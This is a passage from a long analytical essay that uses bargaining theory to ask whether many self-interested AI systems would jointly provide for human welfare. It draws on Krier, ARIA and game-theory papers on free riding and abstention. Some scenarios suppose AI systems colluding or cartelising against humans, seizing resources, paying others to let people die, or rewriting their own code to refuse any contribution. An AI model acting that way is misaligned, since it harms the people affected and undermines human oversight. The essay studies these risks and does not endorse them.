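Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI will greatly reduce the transaction costs of bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks societies rely on blunt rules because the people affected by a problem can't easily find each other, state exact terms and settle. In his proposal, everyone has an AI agent as a personal advocate. The agent learns its owner's preferences over many conversations and bargains with millions of other agents. It might learn, for example, that its owner tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.

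Suppose a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent posts a high price for letting diesel trucks in. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then pays the residents or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to the hospital, the agents let her car through for free. A council could only close the street to traffic or leave it open.

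Krier also imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Today, no resident has enough at stake to organise the rest. The residents' AI agents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting the pollution. Krier writes that they would "solve the collective action problem instantly".

Whether residents would join the coalition depends on who holds the right. Suppose the extra emissions would do $100 of harm to each resident, or $1 million in total. If the factory needs the coalition's permission, it pays the coalition, which divides the money among its members. Residents who stay out miss a payment, so they have good reason to join. If the factory may emit as it likes, the residents have to raise the money to stop it, and each does better by free riding. Forming the coalition faster does not change that. The thousand systems are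 in the same position as the residents who have to pay.

When a project needs everyone's permission, one owner may demand an absurd price. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to address this. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that homeowners do best by answering honestly, since exaggerating may prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

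This argument fails for the owner with the highest minimum. Suppose five owners would accept $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and all must agree to the same price. The price is then $50,000 each, and the fifth owner can raise it to $60,000 by claiming to need that much, if the developer will pay it. Krier's other safeguards would tax an owner who claims that a home is worth $10 million on that amount, and would make residents who veto a project compensate the people who lose by the veto. These could work, but they require an authority that can tax and fine people, which cheaper communication does not provide.

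Krier accepts the objection that agents do not eliminate costs but shift them to computing, privacy protection and setup. He replies that critics underestimate how much costs would fall. A negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing tomorrow. Governments or charities could pay for basic agents for the poor, and he expects the cost of those agents to approach zero as the technology spreads. Still, he thinks agents would leave most rules alone because constant renegotiation is expensive even for artificial general intelligence. He leaves it to democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights, and to the state to protect people against violence.

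### When the systems bargain for themselves

Krier's agents bargain on behalf of people, so the child with asthma has an agent that can refuse a truck's offer. In the thousand-system example, the AI systems bargain for themselves and no agent represents humans, so lower transaction costs help humans only as much as the systems care about human welfare. Krier's remedies for the poor also assume a government that wants poor people to have a say.

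Bargaining is easier in one respect for an AI system that represents itself, because it avoids the costs of instructing and supervising an agent. An agent that works for someone else has to find out what that person wants. *The Coasean Singularity*, a National Bureau of Economic Research book chapter by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, identifies two ways this can fail: people cannot fully state their preferences, and agents misread what people do state. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, similarly warns that when agents lower some transaction costs, the costs of specifying a task and monitoring the agent become the limiting ones.

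Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligence. They discuss agents that consumers and firms use to shop, hire and negotiate, so their conclusions apply to self-interested AI systems only by analogy. But their central argument is general. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance have mostly required human labour, and software may be able to do this work at very little additional cost each time. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is expensive. If agents make markets cheap to use, firms may outsource work they now do themselves, and designers can build markets that would have been too demanding for human participants.

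### Which costs computation lowers

Among transaction costs, computation most clearly lowers search costs. An AI agent can contact thousands of possible partners at once, whereas a person can contact only a sample of them. A thousand AI systems on a common network would have little trouble finding one another.

Bargaining also becomes easier, because an agent does not tire and can hold many negotiations in parallel. Shahidi and colleagues note that standard bargaining models assume impatient people whose time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and continue for months. It can make offers easily, but it is also under less pressure to settle. If the systems take a year to agree on who pays to keep a valley habitable, the delay could affect the people living there far more than the systems.

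AI also makes agreements cheaper to draft. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan by the British government's research funder ARIA for a programme on secure dealings between AI agents, gives the example of sharing medical data while protecting privacy. This now takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptography, which a large drug company can afford but a small clinic cannot. Agents might arrange it in seconds. For a deal about human welfare, though, the systems must also agree on what they are promising. Faster drafting lets them cover more cases, but it does not settle whether someone who leads a sheltered life or exists as an uploaded mind is living well.

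The effect on monitoring costs is harder to judge. ARIA states that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, yet it is funding the programme because agents still lack the tools to trust one another. One such tool is programmable cryptography, which lets a party prove that it ran a computation correctly, or compute on encrypted data. ARIA considers it not yet practical for many uses. Secure hardware can already do similar things, but with weaker guarantees. ARIA has also funded a small project, described in its *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, on whether AI agents that distrust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own contracts.

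With such tools, agents could make promises that people cannot. Two agents might read each other's code and simulate what the other will do, or prove that they have deleted information they received. But human welfare depends on air, water, farmland and buildings, and a proof about a computation does not show that the air is clean. ARIA asks how an agent could verify that a sensor reading is genuine or that a factory did what its owner claims. It wants to fund research on physical forms of proof, some of which is barely a field yet. Until such methods work, a promise not to pollute a river will be harder to check than a promise to transfer money.

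Enforcement depends only partly on computation. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which the parties deposit money that software releases when they meet the terms. Escrow makes a payment cheap to enforce once the money is deposited, but it does not make a system deposit its unit, and it cannot by itself stop a stronger system from seizing the valley.

All these improvements would also help systems that want to do something humans would hate. ARIA lists the risk that agents skilled in cryptography may "collude and cartelise against humans". Cheap messages and reliable escrow would make it easier for the 100 hostile systems in the earlier example to pay the 900 friendly ones to let some people die.

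### Counting the negotiations

If each of *n* systems had to negotiate separately with every other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1)/2 negotiations, or 499,500 for a thousand systems. If each system instead sent its terms to a shared hub, the hub could collect them in 1,000 messages and send the result back in another 1,000.

| Systems | Pairwise negotiations | Messages to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |
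| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

At Krier's price of $10,000 for a human negotiation, 499,500 negotiations would cost almost $5 billion. At the machine price of one cent each, they would cost $4,995. A hub would reduce the total to $10 million at the human price and $10 at the machine price.

The same comparison can be made in units of resources. If all thousand systems agree to give their unit, they end up 9,000 units better off in total. Pairwise negotiations would use up that gain if each took about 0.018 units, but a hub would still be worthwhile as long as each message took less than 9 units. So if every system is willing to deal, the narrow transaction costs should not be a serious obstacle, even for systems much less efficient than Krier expects.

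Pairwise bargaining would not produce the deal anyway. If two systems agree that both will give, each gets 0.02 from the two units and loses 1, so each is 0.98 worse off. No agreement among fewer than 101 systems benefits its members. A hub can put a proposal to all thousand systems at once, but they would also have to trust it. ARIA warns that when agents deal through a shared platform, whoever runs it controls identities, rules and fees. A hub also only collects answers, so a system that wants the others to give can still claim not to care about humans.

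### New costs of cheap messages

When messages take almost no effort to send, there may be too many to read easily. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of AI tools that write a custom cover letter for every job. Each applicant gains by applying to more jobs, but employers receive so many applications that finding the right person becomes harder. Economists call this congestion. It is an externality because each extra application takes employers' time away from other applicants, and the sender doesn't bear that loss. A hub for the thousand systems could face the same problem if each system kept sending revised offers in the hope of slightly better terms.

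One remedy is to charge for messages. Shahidi and colleagues expect social networks to charge for posts, and they point to a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for visits. They compare these charges to Pigouvian taxes, which Coase had argued against. Bargaining may therefore work better with a small fee than at the lowest possible cost.

A reader commenting on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows how much a party wants something. A resident who gives up an evening to attend a planning meeting probably cares about the result. If an AI agent can send a thousand objections with no effort, the number of objections is no longer good evidence of how much people care. Likewise, if the thousand AI systems could each say how much they value humans without giving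 anything up, their statements would carry little information.

Agents also give participants new ways to hide information. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to respond to better search by making prices more confusing, as some did after the internet made prices easier to compare. They also expect fake identities to become a bigger problem, with one participant posing as many to gain influence. An AI system could cast twenty votes in a decision about cost-sharing, or keep most of its resources under an identity that never joins the deal. Checking identities would add to the cost of bargaining. If all the systems could let others inspect their accounts and code, most of this cost would disappear, but systems with something to hide would have a reason to refuse.

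The cost of negotiating could also rise with the stakes. Shahidi and colleagues doubt that AI agents can charge what star lawyers charge, because software is cheap to copy. But if more computing power wins better terms, both sides will buy more of it when more is at stake. Their extra spending may mostly cancel out, as when two firms hire more expensive lawyers for the same lawsuit. Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to extra computing to shrink eventually, which would limit this spending. Another reader of Krier's essay worried that people with stronger agents might cheat the payment system, and that agents may differ in ability more than humans do.

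### Small costs paid before the bargaining

A cost can do far more damage than its size suggests if the parties must pay it before they know the terms. In Anderlini and Felli's 1997 model, two parties, A and B, can make a deal worth 1 in total. Before they can negotiate, A has to spend *c*ₐ and B has to spend *c*ᵦ on preparation, such as setting aside time, studying the law, or agreeing on the language that the contract will use. A will then receive a share *s* of the deal's value, and B will receive 1 − *s*, depending on how strong a bargainer each is. The deal is worth making if

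*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ < 1

But A gains by preparing only if *s* is greater than *c*ₐ, and B only if 1 − *s* is greater than *c*ᵦ. Suppose preparation costs A 0.3 and B 0.1, and A, the weaker bargainer, would receive 0.2. The deal would produce a net gain of 0.6, but A would lose 0.1 by taking part, so it stays away. Once A has prepared, it can't recover the cost by refusing a poor offer, so B has no reason to offer more. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

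B could try to solve this by promising A an extra 0.15 for turning up. A would then gain 0.05 and B would gain 0.55. But the promise is also a contract that the parties have to spend something to prepare. Anderlini and Felli show that there is always an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither party gains by changing alone, in which they never negotiate the promise and so the main deal fails too. If the parties can also renegotiate their way out of inefficient outcomes at every stage, this failure is the only equilibrium. A further contract to cover the cost of the promise may not help, since it has preparation costs of its own. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2006) makes the same argument against bargaining over the costs of bargaining.

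The problem could arise in the valley example, where the miner would net 2.99 by digging and the other 999 systems would together lose 9.99. Suppose those systems have already appointed one representative, who is skilled enough to get the miner to stop for 3.00. The miner would then gain only 0.01 by agreeing. If preparing for the talks costs it 0.02, it will skip them and dig up the valley, and the systems as a whole will miss out on a gain of almost 7 units.

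In this model, a cost blocks the deal only if it is larger than one party's share. Anderlini and Felli (1999), in *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation*, reach a harsher result for negotiations with many rounds, where the parties take turns making offers and both must pay to attend each round. If both pay the same amount and lose almost nothing by waiting, they can reach a deal only when each one's cost per round is at most about a third of the deal's value. When the cost is between a third and a half, the deal would still be worthwhile, but they never make it. At lower costs they may make it, but they may also stay away forever because each expects the other not to come.

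If everyone knows which round will be the last, any cost of attending, even one millionth, prevents a deal. The party that receives the final offer has no later round to wait for, so the other side can offer it nothing. Knowing this, the receiving party won't pay to attend. The final round therefore never takes place, so the round before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out that round and every earlier one. With no attendance cost, the standard version of this game ends in immediate agreement.

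Without a fixed last round, the parties can support an agreement by threatening delay or worse terms if someone skips a meeting. But carrying out such a threat hurts both parties, so they would rather forget the missed meeting and start again. Anderlini and Felli model this as a chance that both parties forget all the earlier rounds. If that chance is high enough, the threats no longer work, and any positive cost rules out a deal.

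For AI systems, this means that costs near zero can't safely be treated as zero, but not that the systems would abandon a large deal over a millionth of a unit. The extreme results arise only when both parties incur a new cost in every round and cannot commit to fair terms beforehand. A system already connected to a shared network may face no extra cost to attend. If either party could prepare for both, the deal would fail only when each party's cost exceeded its own share. The binding commitments that ARIA hopes for could also help, provided the systems can make them without another costly negotiation. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson studied a related effect of small costs in larger groups, where a party can also hope that the others will go ahead without it.

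### What remains when bargaining is free

One can separate transaction costs from incentive problems by assuming that messages, drafts and inspections cost nothing, then asking whether any system would still gain by undermining the deal.

| Obstacle | What remains at zero cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the other systems | Nothing |
| Exchanging and comparing offers | Nothing |
| Writing detailed terms | Any disagreement about what it means for humans to live well |
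| Congestion | Nothing, if reading messages is free as well |
| Preparing before the talks | Nothing at exactly zero, but possibly a failed deal at any cost above it |
| Staying out while others pay | A gain of 0.99, if the deal goes ahead anyway |
| Claiming not to care about humans | The same 0.99, if the others believe the claim |
| Demanding a larger payment | In the valley, up to 7 units more for the miner |
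| Breaking a promise after the others have given | A gain of 0.99, unless someone can punish it |

Cheap computation deals well with the first two obstacles and reduces most of the costs that come before and after a negotiation. It doesn't change what a party can gain by staying out, lying, holding out or breaking promises, and AI systems might find it easier than people do to spot and exploit these opportunities.

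Removing transaction costs can even make an agreement less stable. In Aivazian and Callen's example of two polluting factories and a third firm, the best three-way deal was worth $40,000, but however the firms split it, some pair could do better by leaving. Suppose the three have already made their deal, and any pair that leaves must spend $700 on a new agreement. A split of $4,700 for A, $9,700 for B and $25,600 for C then holds, because no pair would gain more than $700 by leaving.

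## Why a system may stay out of the bargain

The optimistic argument's third premise, that every system takes part, can fail even if negotiating costs nothing and every contract is binding. A system may abstain, that is, stay out of a negotiation to benefit from what the others agree to.

### The decision to attend

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier accounts of the theorem had overlooked part of what makes a bargain voluntary, the freedom not to join it. They therefore split the problem into two stages. First, each party decides on its own whether to join. Then those who join bargain as the theorem supposes and choose whatever is best for them as a group.

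In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) allow a party to commit itself not to hear or answer any offer for as long as it likes, but it cannot make an offer of its own during that time. They consider the ability to commit uncontroversial and the restriction on making offers more debatable.

Dixit and Olson used a public good that the parties provide either in full or not at all. A sea wall around a human city is an example. The wall costs 10 units, six AI systems could pay for it, and each values it at 4. If two systems attend, the wall is worth only 8 to them and they do not build it. If three attend, it is worth 12 to them, so they build it, pay 3.33 each and gain 0.67 each.

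Exactly three systems attending is an equilibrium. Each of the three is pivotal, meaning its decision determines whether the wall is built, so a system that leaves loses its 0.67. A fourth system that joined would pay 2.5 for a wall it would get anyway. This outcome is also efficient, since the city gets its whole wall. But nobody attending is also an equilibrium, because one system arriving alone cannot change the outcome.

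Even if the systems avoid the empty meeting, they have to settle which three will pay. Each would rather be one of the three outsiders, who gain 4. If they can't settle this beforehand, each might attend with some probability. In equilibrium, that probability makes attending and staying away equally good, since otherwise every system would either certainly attend or certainly stay away. In the table, only the number of systems changes, while the wall's cost and value stay the same.

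| Systems | Chance that each attends | Chance that they build the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 44% | 23% |
| 6 | 20% | 9% |
| 12 | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 3% |

With three systems, each knows that the wall depends on it. Adding systems makes the wall worth more to the group, but also gives each system more reason to hope that others will turn up. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, likewise summarises Dixit and Olson's own result as showing that an efficient outcome in the mixed equilibrium becomes less likely as the number of players grows. In the laboratory, however, Hong and Lim (2016) found that abstention did less damage than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups.

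The systems might do better if they could meet again. Those present could refuse to build the wall until every system had come, so staying away would only delay it. But they must be willing to carry out that threat. If five of the six systems attend, they can build now for 2 each or wait for the sixth and pay 1.67 each, so waiting is worthwhile only if another meeting costs each of them less than 0.33. If 999 of a thousand attend, waiting for the last one saves each of them about 0.00001, so almost any cost of meeting again is too high. Dixit and Olson likewise concluded that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model.

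### A stable group of 101

In the thousand-system example, each further unit given improves human welfare, so a small group can reach a deal that benefits its members while leaving most of the possible gains unrealized. Suppose the systems that attend all give their units if this makes each of them better off, and otherwise all keep them.

| Systems that attend | Units for humans | Gain to each that attends | Gain to each that stays out |
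|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 101 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 102 | 102 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 500 | 4 | 5 |
| 999 | 999 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | none stay out |

A group of 101 is stable. If one member leaves, the other 100 would only break even by giving, so they stop, and the member that left loses its gain of 0.01. If an outsider joins, its gain drops from 1.01 to 0.02. No larger group is stable, because if one member left, the rest would still give, and the member that left would be 0.99 better off.

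Humans therefore receive 101 units out of a possible 1,000. The systems gain 909 in total instead of 9,000. The members together get 1.01 of that, and the rest goes to the 899 systems that gave nothing.

If the systems cared more about human welfare, more of them would not join the bargain. The stable group is the smallest one in which giving is worthwhile, and that group gets smaller as the systems put more weight on human welfare.

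| Weight each system gives human welfare | Size of the stable group, and units for humans | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 501 | 50% |
| 1% | 101 | 10% |
| 10% | 11 | 1% |
| 50% | 3 | 0.3% |

At a weight of 0.2%, the deal needs half the systems, and each system in that half is pivotal. At 50%, three systems are enough to make giving worthwhile, and the other 997 can rely on them. The group needed keeps shrinking as the weight rises, until the weight passes 100% and no deal is needed. The size of the group doesn't depend on the total number of systems. A million systems at 1% would also have a stable group of 101, and humans would receive about a ten-thousandth of the total.

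Even the 101 units depend on the right number of systems attending. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, each system attends with a probability of about 0.11%, so about one attends on average, and the chance that at least 101 do is less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. A small loss from attending is enough to rule out the stable group too. If attending takes 0.02 units from each system that comes, each of the 101 members would lose 0.01 on balance and so would stay away. Members of a group of 110 would still gain overall, but each would do better by leaving the deal to the other 109. Humans would then get nothing, although the full deal would bring each system a gain of 9.

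### Two parties and more than two

Some of this damage comes from coordination failures, and a defender of Coase could reply that AI systems would be good at avoiding them. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) set such failures aside by considering only "consistent" equilibria, roughly, those in which the parties never settle for one equilibrium when another would suit all of them better. They found that with two parties, every consistent equilibrium is efficient, whether or not attendance is compulsory. With more than two parties and voluntary attendance, in some cases every consistent equilibrium is inefficient. Parties provide too little of a public good because some of them strategically abstain. Ellingsen and Paltseva think collective ownership of some assets could avoid this problem.

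*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) retells one of their examples, in which four players have equal budgets and each values a unit of the public good at 40% of a unit kept. If each budget is one unit and all four players contribute, each ends up with 1.6. If one stays away, the other three still gain by contributing and get 1.2 each, while the absent player gets 2.2.

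When there are only two parties, a system gains nothing by staying out, because the other has nobody left to make a deal with. Suppose two AI systems each value a unit given to humans at 60% of a unit they keep. If both give, both gain, since each unit given is worth 1.2 to the pair. If one stays out, the other keeps its unit because it would lose 0.4 on net by giving it, and the absent system misses the deal it hoped to benefit from. With three such systems, if one stays out, the other two can still make a deal.

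In a 2011 paper, Ellingsen and Paltseva consider two further objections to Dixit and Olson. The first is the familiar one that well-defined property rights would include the power to exclude. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, so it's unclear why the players would fail to coordinate on one. To answer both, Ellingsen and Paltseva looked for a good whose owners can exclude others and a game with no efficient equilibrium.

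Their example is two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheap one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families do best by buying the good cable together, which leaves each with 8. Suppose family A refuses to contribute, and family B expects to sell A access later for half of what access is worth to A. B would end up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. A then pays 10 for access worth 20 and is left with 10, more than the 8 it would have had from joining at the start.

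In this example, a party can gain by abstaining even though there are only two parties. The example differs from the game in the 2016 paper in that the families bargain again after one of them has bought a cable. It also differs from the case of human welfare, since no AI system could charge the others for access to human flourishing. But the example shows that giving owners the power to exclude does not always restore efficiency, so a defender of the theorem can't blame the problem entirely on non-excludable goods.

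According to Ellingsen and Paltseva, a party is tempted to stay out of negotiations when another party's contribution can replace its own. A beekeeper and an apple grower each benefit from the other's business, but neither can supply what the other does, so neither gains by avoiding talks. Contributions to feeding humans are replaceable, since it doesn't matter which system grows the food. Contributions to keeping the atmosphere breathable may not be, if a single system can ruin it for everyone. In that case the bargain needs every system's agreement, so a system gains nothing by letting the others negotiate alone, though it may demand a large payment for agreeing.

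### Cost-sharing rules that nobody has to join

The systems could try to adopt a fair rule for sharing costs instead of open-ended bargaining. Since the 1970s, economists have designed rules under which self-interested people would provide an efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, object that these designs assume everyone must take part. They examine Lindahl mechanisms, which charge each participant its own price for the public good, set so that all want the same amount. They ask whether each party would rather join than stay out when all the others have joined.

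In one example, two parties start with 3 and 4 units. Each party's utility is the amount it keeps plus a multiple of the logarithm of the amount of public good. The multiple is 2 for the first party and 3 for the second.

| Who joins | Amount of the public good | First party's utility | Second party's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Only the second | 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 |
| Only the first | 2 | 2.39 | 6.08 |

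Each party prefers to stay out if the other joins. By staying out, the first gets 5.20 instead of 4.22, and the second gets 6.08 instead of 5.83. Saijo and Yamato prove that, for preferences like these and for Cobb-Douglas preferences, another standard type, no Lindahl mechanism can guarantee that everyone wants to join. As the number of parties increases, the range of preferences and budgets for which everyone would join shrinks and finally disappears. Saijo and Yamato take this as support for Olson's 1965 conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide a public good.

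The result rules out a family of cost-sharing rules but not every bargain. In the example, the two parties have a combined utility of 10.05 if both join and 9.49 if only the second does. The second party could add a side payment of 0.99 to persuade the first to join. The first would then have 5.21 and the second 4.84, both more than if the first had stayed out. Lindahl prices don't allow such a payment, so the two-party failure in Saijo and Yamato's example is compatible with Ellingsen and Paltseva's finding that two parties who can write any contract they like reach an efficient outcome.

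Saijo and Yamato also ask what a party expects the others to do if it stays away. Staying away looks attractive to a party that expects everyone else to join, while a party that expects the whole scheme to collapse has a strong reason to join. Between these extremes, the choice depends on whether the party expects more than a critical number of others to follow it. In the thousand-system example, a system gains 9 by joining a full meeting. If it stays out and *k* others follow, it gains 0.01(999 − *k*), which is more than 9 as long as *k* is below 99. So a system would stay out unless it thought its decision would lead about a hundred others to do the same.

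*Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2011) lets contributors choose both the amount of a public good and how to divide its cost. In this model, a group of contributors that can withstand free riding always exists, but the result is usually inefficient for the population as a whole.

### Committing one after another

In Dixit and Olson's game, the parties decide whether to take part without seeing what the others decide. Abstention can do much less damage if they commit one at a time and can see each other's commitments. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, study this case with binding agreements and full information. In their model, each region can produce *z* units of pollution control at a cost to itself of *z*²/2, and each unit is worth 1 to every region. One more unit is therefore worth *s* to a coalition of *s* regions, so the coalition has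 each member produce *s* units.

With four regions, the first to move does best by standing alone. It produces 1 unit at a cost of 0.5 and correctly predicts that the other three will form a coalition and produce 9, so it gets 9.5. If all four cooperated, they would produce 16 units and each would get 8 after costs. With five regions, the first does better by joining the others. If it stood alone, one of the remaining four would do the same, and only three would cooperate. The first region would then get 10.5, compared with 12.5 if all five worked together, so all five cooperate and the outcome is efficient. The next group sizes at which all regions cooperate are eight and thirteen.

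The same reasoning applies to the thousand systems. Suppose they commit one at a time and a system joins if it is indifferent.

- If 101 systems have not yet committed, they all give, because one more departure would end the deal.
- If 201 have not yet committed, a system that stands aside sets off further departures until only 101 are left to give. It would gain 1.01 from their gifts, which is exactly what it gains by giving along with the other 200. So all 201 give.
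- The same thing happens at 301, at 401, and so on up to 901.

The first 99 systems therefore stay out of the bargain, and the last 901 give. Humans receive 901 units, compared with 101 when the systems decide without seeing one another's choices. Each system that gives does so because it predicts that if it left, 99 others would leave too.

This depends on every system working out a long chain of decisions correctly and trusting the others to do the same, which AI systems may manage better than people. It also requires every commitment to be final. In Ray and Vohra's model, a coalition cannot change its members once formed. They acknowledge that this assumption matters and that it is unclear how to drop it.

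### Refusing to go ahead without the absentee

If commitments are not final, the systems can renegotiate after 101 of them reach an agreement. The 899 outsiders still hold their units, so all thousand could gain from bargaining again. The traditional argument for the Coase theorem is that parties will renegotiate when an agreement leaves gains unused. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) shows that renegotiation can deter parties from staying out of the bargain.

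His example has three players with one unit each, who value a unit of the public good at 60% of a unit kept.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Players 2 and 3, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three contribute | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Players 2 and 3 contribute without player 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| They do so, and all three then renegotiate | 2.47 | 1.47 | 5.4 |

Player 1 seems to gain by staying away, since 2.2 is more than 1.8. But a deal between players 2 and 3 leaves a possible gain of 0.8 unused, so all three will bargain again. Player 1 is now in a strong position because it keeps its 2.2 if the new talks fail. If the three split the extra 0.8 equally, player 1 ends up with 2.47 and the others with 1.47 each.

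Players 2 and 3 can foresee this. If they refuse to make a deal without player 1, all three start the next round from the original position, with 1 each, and the full agreement gives them 1.8 each. They prefer 1.8 to 1.47, so they refuse. Player 1 would gain nothing by staying away and would risk the collapse of the talks, so it attends from the start.

Players 2 and 3 do better by refusing than by going ahead, so the refusal isn't a punishment they would regret carrying out. Okada's solution also rules out grudges against a player who stayed away in an earlier round, because the players' decisions depend only on who has joined, what contract is in force and what has happened in the current round.

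In each round of the full game, players who have not yet joined first decide whether to do so. A randomly chosen member of the group then proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the other members accept it. With probability *ε*, the talks then stop for good and everyone acts under the contract in force. Otherwise another round begins. If *ε* is 100%, there is only one round, and Okada notes that typically only a small group joins, as in Dixit and Olson's game.

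Refusing makes sense only if *ε* is small enough. For *n* parties that each give the public good a weight of *w*, the others refuse to go ahead without a single absentee if

*ε* < 1 / ((*n* − 1)(*nw* − 1))

With Okada's three players, this limit is 62.5%, so the players would refuse even if the talks were more likely than not to collapse. With a thousand systems at 1%, the limit is about 1 in 9,000. Each of the 999 gains about 8.999 if they go ahead without the absentee and then renegotiate, and 9 if they refuse and later get a full deal. Refusing can therefore gain each of them only about a thousandth of a unit, and it puts 9 units at risk. If the chance of collapse is above the limit, they do better to go ahead, and the absentee gains almost 10.

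### What Okada proves

Okada's first theorem is that for every sufficiently small *ε*, there is an efficient equilibrium in which all the players attend in the first round. As *ε* approaches zero, the agreement approaches the Nash bargaining solution. That solution gives each player what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the gains that depends on how often it gets to propose.

The second theorem applies for any *ε* above zero, in every equilibrium of the kind Okada considers in which players do not randomise. Even if some players stay out at first, at least one more joins in each round, so everyone has joined after at most *n* rounds unless the talks stop earlier. The chance that everyone joins is at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is only about 37% for a thousand players and a 1-in-1,000 chance per round that the talks stop.

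Unlike the first theorem, the second also requires that when one more player joins a group, the enlarged group can do strictly better than its members could before. Okada says this holds for linear public goods whenever *w* is between 1/*n* and 1, but his algebra works only if two players alone would gain by contributing, which requires *w* to be above 50%. When *w* is 1%, a group of 50 systems gains nothing when another system joins, since 51 systems still do best by keeping their units. The second theorem as it stands therefore does not cover the thousand systems. A different proof might, because a system that joined a small group could expect others to follow.

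Both theorems rest on several other assumptions:

- Contracts are binding, and someone enforces them.
- There is only one coalition, and it never shrinks. A player that has joined cannot leave.
- The players know one another's payoffs and everything that has happened so far.
- At least one player attends in the first round. Without this assumption there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever attends, and Okada excludes it from the analysis.

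The rule against leaving makes the efficient result much easier to reach, because systems in the thousand-system example are tempted to leave a group that will keep giving. Okada considers it reasonable to assume a single coalition for global public goods such as a stable climate, where there is only one good to provide. The assumption may be less reasonable for AI systems with different ideas of a good human life, since groups of them could prefer separate deals.

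Okada's results are compatible with Ellingsen and Paltseva's because Okada lets the parties negotiate again, while Ellingsen and Paltseva let them negotiate only once before acting. The AI case depends on whether, after one system has stayed away, the others can still wait for it without losing too much.

### Faster talks and firmer refusals

Fast bargaining makes waiting less risky. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the talks collapse for good, perhaps because a war breaks out among the systems. If a round takes a day, the chance of collapse per round is about 1 in 3,500. That is above the limit of 1 in 9,000, so the 999 systems would not wait for the last one. If a round takes an hour, the chance falls to about 1 in 83,000, which is low enough for them to wait. This gives AI systems an advantage over human diplomats, who may need years for a round of treaty talks.

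Faster bargaining helps less if the refusals themselves create the danger. Each failed round might lead some system to give up on the bargain and seize what it wants. Shorter rounds would not lower the chance of collapse per round, so the systems could expect the same number of rounds before collapse and would only get through them sooner.

A system could also make its refusal permanent. Suppose it rewrites its own code so that it will never contribute to human welfare or take part in talks about it, and lets the others inspect the result. The other 999 can no longer gain by waiting, because their best remaining deal is the one without it. They make that deal and gain 8.99 each, while the system that refused gains 9.99. People find it hard to make such a commitment believable because they can change their minds. ARIA hopes that inspecting each other's code will help agents trust one another.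 The same inspection would make this commitment easier to believe.

If one system can do this, so can the rest, and each would have an incentive to do it first. Up to 899 systems could drop out and still leave 101 that benefit from giving, but if 900 drop out at once, humans get nothing. If systems drop out publicly and one at a time, the risk of starting a chain of departures might stop them much earlier, as in the sequence that ended with 901 systems giving. The outcome would then depend largely on whether systems could make such changes in secret and reveal them later.

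Bloch and Gomes (2004), in *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options*, study bargaining in which players can make some decisions permanent. They find that an efficient equilibrium exists for very patient players if what a player gets by leaving does not depend on what the others do. This condition fails when a system abstains from providing for humans, because everything it gains comes from what the others then provide.

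Okada's argument also assumes that the deal will keep its value until the next round, but some harm to humans can't be undone. If the systems refuse to protect a valley until the last of them joins, and a miner floods it in the meantime, a later contract can't bring back the people who lived there. If waiting would permanently destroy more than about a nine-thousandth of the deal's value, the 999 systems would go ahead without the absentee. The more urgent the humans' need, the less believable the threat to wait becomes, and the safer it is for a system to stay out.

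## Conditional contracts and hidden values

A system that is willing to contribute to human welfare, but not alone, can make its promise conditional. In an assurance contract, every signer promises to contribute if enough others sign, and nobody contributes if too few do. A system that signs no longer risks ending up 0.99 worse off as the only contributor. But whoever drafts the contract must decide how many signatures to require and which systems to ask. Both choices depend on the optimistic argument's fourth premise, that the systems' values are known.

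### Wasted effort and free rides

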